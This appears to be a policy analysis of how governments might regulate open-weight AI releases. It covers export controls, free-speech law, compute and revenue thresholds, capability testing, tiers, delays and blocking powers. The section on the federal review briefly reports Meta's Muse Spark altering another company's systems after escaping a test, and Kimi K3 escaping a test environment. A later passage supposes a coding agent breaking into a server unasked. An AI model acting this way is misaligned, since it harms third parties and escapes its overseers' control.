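In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended export controls to some model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a presumption of denial for every application. The bureau reasoned that a terrorist organisation that obtained the weights even once could keep the model's full abilities permanently, and that further copies would be difficult to stop. Companies headquartered in the United States and 18 close partners, such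 as Japan and Germany, were exempt if they met security conditions.

The bureau exempted published weights altogether. The exemption needed a separate justification, because the bureau's argument about permanent access applies even more strongly to a file that anyone can download. The bureau knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also concluded that "for now" the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. For example, small research groups could study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies had used open models to build leading translation tools.

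The controls also exempted closed models below the threshold. Copies of their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so the bureau thought restricting these models would be ineffective. This is the same reasoning as in a marginal-risk assessment.

Exporters did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May, saying it had "stifled American innovation". No company ever had to apply for a licence under the rule, so it provides no evidence about how well such licensing works. Its exemption for open weights was explicitly provisional, and open models have since become much better at hacking.

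The government used export controls on AI models again in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to NCUSCR's *Open or Closed*, this was the first time it had treated a frontier model itself, rather than the chips used to run it, as a controlled item. The order's legality is doubtful, according to Harvard Law Review. A person who sends a question to a hosted model receives an answer but never the weights, so it is hard to call this an export of the model.

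Sending someone the weights fits the legal idea of an export much better, but the regulations exclude software that is already widely available. Export law therefore applies much more clearly to weights that a developer keeps private than to those it has published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that the controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Enforcement would then depend again on hosts and cloud companies, including those abroad.

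### China's draft export catalogue

China's government has far more power over the release of Chinese models. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could use legal or other means to stop a company from publishing weights. It evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open releases have brought China prestige and foreign users, some of whom may later buy Chinese cloud services. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the government's mind, because it already monitors the Chinese internet closely, but he thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests might.

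On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the AI list includes tools that generate malicious code or help find software flaws.

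A Chinese company could still let foreign customers use a model through an API, website or app without coming under these controls, but it might need permission to install the same model on a customer's own computers abroad. The draft therefore targets the transfer of the technology, which could give Chinese companies a reason to sell access instead. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that the distinction could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while the government gains more oversight.

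The controls would not cover technology that is already public, for instance through an open-source release. Other exports involving open-source AI could qualify for simpler treatment, including automatic licensing. It is less clear how the rules would apply to a first upload, when the weights are not yet public. If the upload needed an automatic licence, the developer might face only a formality, but officials would learn of the release and have a chance to intervene. If the exclusion for public technology covered the upload, a developer could escape the controls by publishing, which would make little sense for the most sensitive models.

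The public consultation closed on 15 November. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared, and must keep doing so until the revised catalogue takes effect. Neither the draft nor the registration requirement prevented Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November.

### American proposals aimed at Chinese models

The US debate in July 2026 began mostly as a dispute about copying. According to Uren, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and of adding Chinese companies to the Entity List, which would require American suppliers to get a licence to sell to them. China's commerce ministry replied that the US was politicising technology and trade.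 *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) adds that the Trump administration was reportedly considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia and other companies opposed broad restrictions in their open letter.

These measures would affect published weights very differently. An Entity List designation could make it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology, but it wouldn't prevent an American from downloading Kimi K3. Liability for hosts would probably remove the model from American sites and cloud services. Sanctions might fall under a legal exception, because Harvard Law Review notes that the main sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials", which could include AI models.

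Sharma thinks a true ban on downloads may be unlawful. Congress has restricted only what the government itself buys and uses. For example, the annual defence bill of December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

Sharma reports that seven senators urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models, citing the programme to remove equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, from American networks. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks. Approved costs later rose to $4.98 billion, and the work was unfinished after six years. But a company can usually replace a model more easily than a phone network can replace its base stations. Sharma thinks dependence on Chinese models is shallow so far but expects it to deepen if engineers and software become tied to them.

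### Restriction by origin and restriction by risk

A restriction by origin depends on who made a model, whatever the model can do. If a rule barred federal contractors from using Chinese models, a contractor could not use a small one to translate a menu, but it could use an American open model that was very good at hacking. A restriction by risk, based on tests of what each model can do, would allow the small Chinese model and bar the American one.

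Moonshot may have distilled American models, but that would not show whether publishing Kimi K3 was dangerous. Officials were threatening the Chinese developer over copying. Yet MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, reports that the administration's new voluntary review to identify dangerous models apparently excluded all open-weight models, Chinese or American. MacCarthy argues for mandatory safety testing of every model, whatever its origin.

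A model's country of origin matters for some concerns that capability tests don't address. A Chinese model may give censored answers about Chinese politics, a developer could hide a deliberate flaw in the weights, and an agency that relies on Chinese models may lose access to new versions if China stops exporting them. Data leaking to China is a concern with DeepSeek's own app, but less of one when the weights run on an American company's computers. These are good reasons for a government to be selective about its suppliers, but not to presume that publishing weights is dangerous, since none of them depends on what criminals could do with the model.

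### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, any rule against publishing weights may also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. The closest precedents come from disputes in the 1990s over encryption software, which Rozenshtein (2024) reviews in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*.

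Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department refused permission under its export controls. A federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It declined to rule on object code, the version that a computer runs. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government settled before the rehearing. The opinion therefore has no legal force, though it has influenced other courts.

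In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. The next year, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third court recognised that source code for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against distributing it. The order targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed. So the government may be able to restrict weights even if they are speech.

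Rozenshtein thinks weights usually aren't protected as speech. Programmers can read source code, but even an expert learns almost nothing from looking at a model's billions of numbers, which mainly instruct a machine. Weights do carry information about how a model works, but he cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's point that a padlock also conveys how it works, and nobody treats handing over a padlock as speech. Rozenshtein allows for exceptions, such as distributing weights to protest AI regulation. He also accepts that users may have a right to use AI models, but notes that most people use them through online services and don't need the weights.

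An essay on Lawfare argues that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they contain. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use narrowly designed means. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues instead that a model's output isn't protected speech unless a protected speaker is communicating through it. Rules about models would then resemble rules about loudspeakers, which courts review less strictly. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a similar view of outputs but accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

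Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that Americans have a right to receive ideas "regardless of source". This argument is most relevant to restrictions on Chinese models. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the US market, but the Court relied on the danger that China would collect Americans' data. That reason would be hard to apply to weights that run on an American company's own machines.

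### What a licensing scheme would need

A rule that requires people to get official permission before speaking is a prior restraint, which American courts treat with particular suspicion. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but still classify restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are protected, so he recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme from the start.

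The Supreme Court set out procedural protections against censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas showed them. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. It may hold up the film only for a short, fixed period before going to court, and the court must decide quickly. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require all of these protections for permits that don't depend on what people say, but officials must still follow standards clear enough for a court to review their decisions.

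A presumption that open release is high risk would conflict with *Freedman* if that case applied to weights, because it makes the developer prove that the model is safe. A legally safer scheme would put the burden on the government, as Buytaert would. It would set a published limit on a measured ability, such as breaking into computer networks, so officials could not refuse a licence because they disliked a model's political answers. Officials would have perhaps 30 days to decide, and the developer would have a fast appeal.

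These protections could make the scheme less effective against dangers that take a long time to test for. If a laboratory trial took six months, the government would have to go to court after 30 days with weaker evidence or let the developer publish. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring developers to start testing during training.

### What the US and China could do together

British and American testers published their first assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot released the weights. If they had found that the model could help someone start a pandemic, the US government could have tried to keep it off American hosts, but only China could have stopped the release. If the US and China had agreed to act on such findings, China could have delayed the release while Moonshot still had every copy.

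AsiaOne reports that in September the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI. MacCarthy thinks they could cooperate against cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control if the work stays narrow and technical, as it does when their police forces act together against child abuse networks. He would also make compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling any model in the US, which would give China a reason to cooperate. That condition should matter less to a company that publishes weights mainly for prestige than to one that sells online access to Americans.

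China has its own reasons to cooperate. Its commerce ministry said the draft controls were partly meant to prevent the misuse of AI that writes malicious software and could threaten critical infrastructure. The draft would also ban exporting techniques for genetically modifying dangerous microbes. Joint tests may be easier in biology than in hacking, because a pandemic could spread to both countries. Each government might fear that a shared hacking test would reveal methods it wanted to keep for its spies.

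A modest agreement between the United States and China could be useful. Each country would have its developers test the most capable models before publishing the weights, notify the other of a dangerous result, and hold back any model that exceeded an agreed limit. The two governments could cover most of the leading open models, which CEPS observes come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese developers. Sanctions over distillation would make an agreement harder, because China could suspect that a safety objection was an attempt to protect American companies. An agreement also could not retrieve weights that are already public, so it would need to be in place before a developer trained a model that exceeded the limit.

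## Alternatives: compute thresholds, capability tests, tiers and delays

Any domestic law or agreement between the United States and China would need a way to identify the models it covers. Lawmakers could use openness, the computing power used to train a model, the size of the company behind it or the results of tests. They would then have to choose a consequence, such as a disclosure duty, restricted access, a delayed release or a refusal to allow release.

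Three imagined models make these rules easier to compare. Tejo is the Lisbon company's language model, Pincel is a small image generator, and Serra is a language model almost as capable as the best closed ones. All three developers want to publish their weights, and each is in the jurisdiction of whichever law is under discussion.

| | Pincel | Tejo | Serra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 4 × 10^22 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 8.1 × 10^25 |
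| Developer's yearly revenue | $2 million | $20 million | $300 million |
| What tests find once the testers remove its refusals | Users can adapt it to make sexual images of real people | Nothing that existing open models can't do | It can take over small company networks by itself, better than any open model but not as well as the best closed ones |

### Training compute

A compute threshold is easy to apply, because a developer can estimate the compute before training and nobody has to prove how dangerous the model is. In the EU, the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations can still argue that it doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, doesn't allow that argument. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning.

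Serra is just below SB 53's compute threshold. If its developer spent another 3 × 10^25 operations training it to work as a coding agent, the total would reach 1.11 × 10^26 and SB 53 would apply. But if a different company downloaded Serra and did the same training, neither company would have duties under the law, because SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer only if it has used, or plans to use, enough computing power itself to cross the threshold. This spares the many thousands of people who modify open models, but it also means two identical models can differ in legal status.

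The threshold also misses models that are dangerous in a narrow field. Evo 2, the open model for genetic sequences, used about a fortieth of 10^26 operations, and Pincel used far less. Conversely, the threshold can cover a harmless model because its developer trained it inefficiently. This does little harm under SB 53, where the main consequence is paperwork, but would do much more if the threshold triggered a ban.

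### The state laws and open-weight developers

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the laws of California, New York and Illinois together because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. None of the laws presumes that open release is more dangerous than selling access.

Under SB 53, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so a frontier developer must publish its transparency report by the time it releases the weights. Sharing the model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can send weights to outside testers before publishing the report.

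SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to have a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but Serra's developer is below that threshold. The framework has to describe how the company protects its unreleased weights from theft. A large developer can therefore publish a model without breaking that duty, and SB 53 doesn't require it to control downloaded copies.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires safety frameworks from developers above $500 million. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that these developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

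Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can check whether Meta ran the tests it promised before publishing a model. Meta can arrange this as easily for an open model as for a closed one, but the auditor can't check what happens to the copies after release.

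These laws place very little burden on open release. They also do little to stop a dangerous release, because a developer can truthfully report a serious risk and still publish the weights, unless its own framework forbids it. Even so, Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in applying SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### Revenue

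A revenue test spares volunteers and start-ups from costly duties and is simple to check from a company's accounts. California and New York use it only to decide which frontier developers have the heavier duties. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a federal draft from June 2026 instead counted a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million.

Suppose a start-up with $40 million in revenue published a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. California would require a transparency report, but the federal draft would have required nothing. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, so the start-up might not have had to report to California.

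Revenue is a particularly poor guide to the reach of an open model, because its developer earns little from people who run it at home or use it through other hosts. Serra could have more users than many closed models while its developer's revenue stayed under $500 million. Revenue can sensibly decide who can afford an audit, but it shouldn't decide whether anyone tests a model for dangerous abilities.

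### Testing capability

A rule can depend directly on what a model can do. For an open model, testers would need to remove the refusals first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But some test results will be wrong, and the number of errors depends on how many models are tested.

Suppose four models in the world are dangerous, and a test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of harmless ones. If the test is given only to the 200 models above a compute threshold, and those include all four dangerous ones, it will flag an average of 3.6 dangerous models and 9.8 harmless ones. Regulators could examine those 13 or 14 more closely. If the law instead required the test for 100,000 open models, it would flag about 5,000 harmless ones.

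This is a good reason to use compute as a filter and base the next step on the test results. The filter needs exceptions, though. A regulator could require a biology test for any model trained mainly on genetic data, however little compute it used.

The result also depends on which attacker the testers have in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes that testers specify the attacker in advance using six attributes: skill, knowledge, money, time, organisational capacity and operational infrastructure. Medical researchers similarly publish their analysis plan before a trial so that they can't change the question after seeing the results.

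Two laboratories could compare their results for Serra if they specified the same attacker, but not if they reported only that it "could help hackers."

However, attackers with open weights can share their work. An expert could remove Serra's refusals, fine-tune it on successful attacks and publish a version that a beginner can use. A test that gave the beginner only the original model would then understate the danger. Testers of an open model should therefore have an expert modify it before a beginner uses it, and they could use the taxonomy to state that assumption.

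The taxonomy leaves open how much risk is acceptable, which could decide whether any capable model passes. It cites Anthropic's acknowledgement in February 2026 that the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. If the law required developers of open models to rule out help to every kind of attacker, they could probably never release a model that capable. If it instead required the government to prove substantial help to a particular attacker, many such models would pass, possibly with the same test results.

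### The federal review and open weights

Around the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of AI models. The government disclosed little about how the reviews worked. MacCarthy wrote in August that they apparently excluded open-weight models, partly because of a campaign led by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. He considered the programme voluntary in name only, because a company that refused to cooperate might face export controls or some other intervention.

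The exclusion created an odd incentive, because Serra's developer could expect a review if it sold access to the model but not if it gave the weights to everyone. MacCarthy's own example was Meta's Muse Spark. During a hacking test, an outside testing company's mistake let the closed version 1.1 onto the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would apparently have been exempt from the review. MacCarthy also mentioned that Kimi K3, an open model, had escaped from a test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

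Federal oversight had become much stricter by December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a proposal to require approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing. They also report that the White House's AI task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They do not mention whether open-weight developers had to comply, so it is unclear whether the exclusion still applied. If it did, it mattered more than in August, because the difference in how open and closed models were treated had grown.

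### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for frontier AI by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | What is distinctive about it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
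| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Models must meet safety standards set by the government |

These details come from Hashim and colleagues, whose comparison does not discuss open weights. The effect on open release would depend largely on whether the government acts before or after the upload.

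Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July with Lori Trahan and others. It used California's threshold of 10^26 operations and counted later substantial modification, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, reports that the duties also applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, who would have had to register, publish a safety framework and undergo annual audits. Developers with more than $5 billion counted as very large. They would also have had continuing assessments by licensed verification organisations, according to BillTrack50, another bill-tracking site.

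Fathom, which supports the bill, praises it for setting one standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, without requiring a particular testing method. That flexibility would help open developers, who could rely on filtered training data where a closed developer relies on monitoring. But Serra's developer, with $300 million in revenue, would not have needed the continuing assessments, even though its model could spread more widely than one from a much larger company.

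The July version also let the Commerce Secretary order a company to suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent" catastrophic risk. For open weights, such an order would work only before publication, when the risk might be hard to call imminent because someone might need months to modify Serra and plan an attack. Once an attack was clearly close, the order could stop the developer's own service but not the attacker's copy. A legislature that wants this power to cover open release should therefore base it on whether publication would make a catastrophe substantially more likely, not on whether one is imminent.

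Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Its approval requirement fits open release better, because it would apply while the developer still had every copy. If the regulator took six months to decide, Serra would have to keep its weights private for that time, whatever the tests showed. The main questions for open developers are how the regulator would decide which models are advanced, and whether every later version would need new approval, which could be very expensive for a company that publishes frequent updates.

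The draft SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors published on 2 December, would have government evaluators test models before a company used them internally or released them. Officials might then learn of a dangerous ability months before the planned release. But the evaluators couldn't do this inside Moonshot AI, which is Chinese, and the testing would be expensive for a small American company.

The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Suppose a customer runs Serra as a coding agent, and it breaks into another company's server without anyone asking it to. Serra's developer might have to pay for an incident it could not see or stop. Liability would be much less clear if the customer had fine-tuned Serra first, or had wanted it to attack someone. It would depend on whether the fine-tuned model still counted as the developer's, and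 on whether "unintended" referred to the developer's intentions or the user's.

A draft statute by Dean Ball of OpenAI avoids some of this uncertainty. It lists the ways of distributing a model, such as open-weights release, hosting and installation on a device, so a law using that definition could attach a different duty to each. The draft also treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the result, which would make it clearer who is responsible for a modified Serra. But the makers of the 170,000 or more models derived from Qwen would all be developers too, so lawmakers would need a separate threshold to spare hobbyists the heavy duties.

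The SAFE draft's most serious weakness may be its timetable. Hashim and colleagues report that the emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by months, so people could probably download models as capable as today's best closed ones long before then. In the meantime, the emergency power would be the main federal safeguard. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes that power as one for "serious and immediate danger", which raises the same problem as the word "imminent" in the FRONTIER Act.

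### Tiers of access

A regulator can allow levels of access between publishing a model's weights and keeping them entirely private. In a report for the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan and colleagues propose tiers that restrict access more as the demonstrated risk rises. They note that some of the ten most downloaded open text models in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others, so one rule for all of them would make little sense.

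Under a tiered system, most models would remain fully open. If a model exceeded a defined safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could restrict downloads to vetted researchers. Biomedical archives such as the UK Biobank already work this way. Other researchers could use a sandbox, a controlled environment for experimenting with the model without holding its weights. Government AI safety institutes would help write the thresholds and testing methods. The developer would have to supply credible evidence that a model belonged in a more open tier.

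Tejo would probably be open to everyone. Serra might be limited to vetted security researchers until its developer could show that wider release was safe enough. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never qualify for open release.

The tier for vetted researchers is the weakest part of the design, because it requires every recipient to keep the weights secure. Meta tried something similar with LLaMA 1, and the weights leaked about a week later. Even if each of 100 laboratories had only a 1 percent chance of a leak in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63 percent (1 − 0.99^100). The sandbox is much safer for a dangerous model, though it rules out some experiments and someone has to pay to run it.

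Experts may also disagree about which tier a model belongs in. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from the research organisation RAND. Both concluded that current systems could not create a biological threat without considerable human expertise. But the National Academies concentrated on specialised design tools, while RAND concentrated on language models and was far more worried about how fast they were improving. A regulator who followed RAND might restrict a language model that one who followed the National Academies would only monitor.

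### Delay after early access for defenders

A delay lets defenders use a capable model before its weights are released to everyone. Anthropic's early access programme for Mythos Preview did this with a closed model, and Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3. A law could require a delay whenever a model scored above a set level on a hacking test. If the delay ended automatically, the developer wouldn't have to prove that the model was safe, and a government that wanted more time would have to justify the extension.

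The right length depends on how quickly defenders can repair what the model finds. Suppose Serra can find 1,000 serious flaws that nobody has fixed, and that defenders with early access repair 30 percent of the remaining flaws each month. After t months, the number left is:

Flaws left = 1,000 × 0.7^t

Suppose also that each repair prevents $100,000 of damage and that keeping the weights private costs $20 million a month in lost benefits.

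| Month of delay | Flaws repaired | Damage prevented | Cost of that month | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300 | $30 million | $20 million | Gains $10 million |
| Second | 210 | $21 million | $20 million | Gains $1 million |
| Third | 147 | $14.7 million | $20 million | Loses $5.3 million |

With these invented figures, the delay should last two months. If defenders repaired only 5 percent of the flaws each month, even the first month would prevent only $5 million of damage, and the delay wouldn't be worth its cost. So a delay is most useful when defenders are ready to act. It loses its value if another company publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

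A delay would do very little to reduce the danger from Pincel, or from a model that helped to create a pathogen, because defenders have no quick fix for either. If a law imposed the same delay for every danger, that delay would be too long for some models and far too short for others.

### A last-resort power to block

Even if most models can be published freely, a government may want the power to block a particular release, and several proposals in 2026 included this power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to combine it with a duty of care for AI companies. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

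Anthropic circulated a narrower version in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Registered evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. AI companies could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

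The high thresholds would protect most open releases, including Tejo's and probably Serra's. But because the power requires an imminent risk, it would be weakest for open weights, where acting early matters most. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. An evaluator that depends on repeat business may also be reluctant to upset its client, even if it is paid for every report regardless of the result.

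Buytaert's two-part test in *Responsibility follows control* allows a release to be blocked only if there is clear evidence that publication would make a catastrophe much easier to cause and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The catastrophe need not be imminent. The second part rules out a block if a ban would just send people to another country or website for the same thing. Fraud and ordinary product failures would not be enough to justify a block.

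Buytaert once wanted a software equivalent of the US drug regulator, but now prefers the way governments regulate cars. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and bars can lose their licences. For AI, developers would be responsible for testing, hosting sites for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. Governments would block a model only if these duties could not prevent a serious danger in time.

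This is a sensible division for most models, but the test gives a developer a reason not to examine its model thoroughly. The government needs clear evidence before publication, when the developer has the model and most of the information about it. A developer that ran three easy tests would leave the government with less evidence than a careful one that ran thirty. Buytaert's test would therefore work much better with mandatory testing by someone the developer doesn't choose.

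The requirement to reduce the danger also becomes harder to meet as foreign models improve. If a Chinese company were about to publish a model equal to Serra, blocking Serra would achieve little. The Chinese government could reason the same way about its own company's model, and then both would be published. Each decision would pass Buytaert's test, although both countries might have preferred that neither model be published.

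### The three models under each rule

The table shows what would happen to the three models under the main rules. For the proposals that set no exact limits, it assumes that Serra counts as advanced and exceeds a limit on hacking ability, while the other two do not.

| Rule | Pincel | Tejo | Serra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption based on openness | High risk | High risk | High risk |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | Below it | Below it | Presumed to carry systemic risk |
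| SB 53, as first trained | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| SB 53, after its developer's further training | No duties | No duties | Transparency report |
| FRONTIER Act, July version, after the same training | No duties | No duties | Registration, safety framework and annual audits |
| Federal review, if it excludes open weights | No review | No review | No review |
| MONITOR Act | Can publish | Can publish | Must wait for approval |
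| Tiers of access | Open to all | Open to all | Vetted researchers or a sandbox |
| Delay for defenders | No delay | No delay | Perhaps two months |
| Buytaert's test | Can publish | Can publish | Can probably publish |

Tejo's result is the simplest. The model adds nothing dangerous to what people can already download, and only a presumption based on openness would treat it as high risk. Its developer might spend months rebutting that presumption or give up, and neither would make anyone safer.

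Pincel also falls outside every rule except the one based on openness, although it is the most likely of the three to harm someone soon. The narrower laws on training data, abusive tools and images would still be a better remedy than the presumption, but a frontier AI law alone would do nothing about the harm.

The rules differ most in how they treat Serra. Its developer has no duties in California for the model as first trained, but the MONITOR Act would require permission to publish it. Buytaert's test would probably allow publication because closed models can already attack small networks more reliably than Serra can, and the likely damage falls short of a catastrophe. A two-month delay would give defenders some of the benefit of a restriction without keeping Serra closed indefinitely.

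Suppose the tests had shown that Serra could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, and that no other available model could. SB 53 would still require at most a report. The two-month delay would be almost useless, and giving the weights to a hundred laboratories would be reckless. A regulator with the power to approve releases could refuse this one, and Buytaert's test would support blocking it. Anthropic's draft might not support blocking it if officials had to show that an attack was imminent.

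If a specialised biology model the size of Tejo had the same ability, none of the rules in the table with a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations would cover it. Regulators would find the danger before publication only if a rule based on something other than compute, such as the type of training data, required the developer to test the model.
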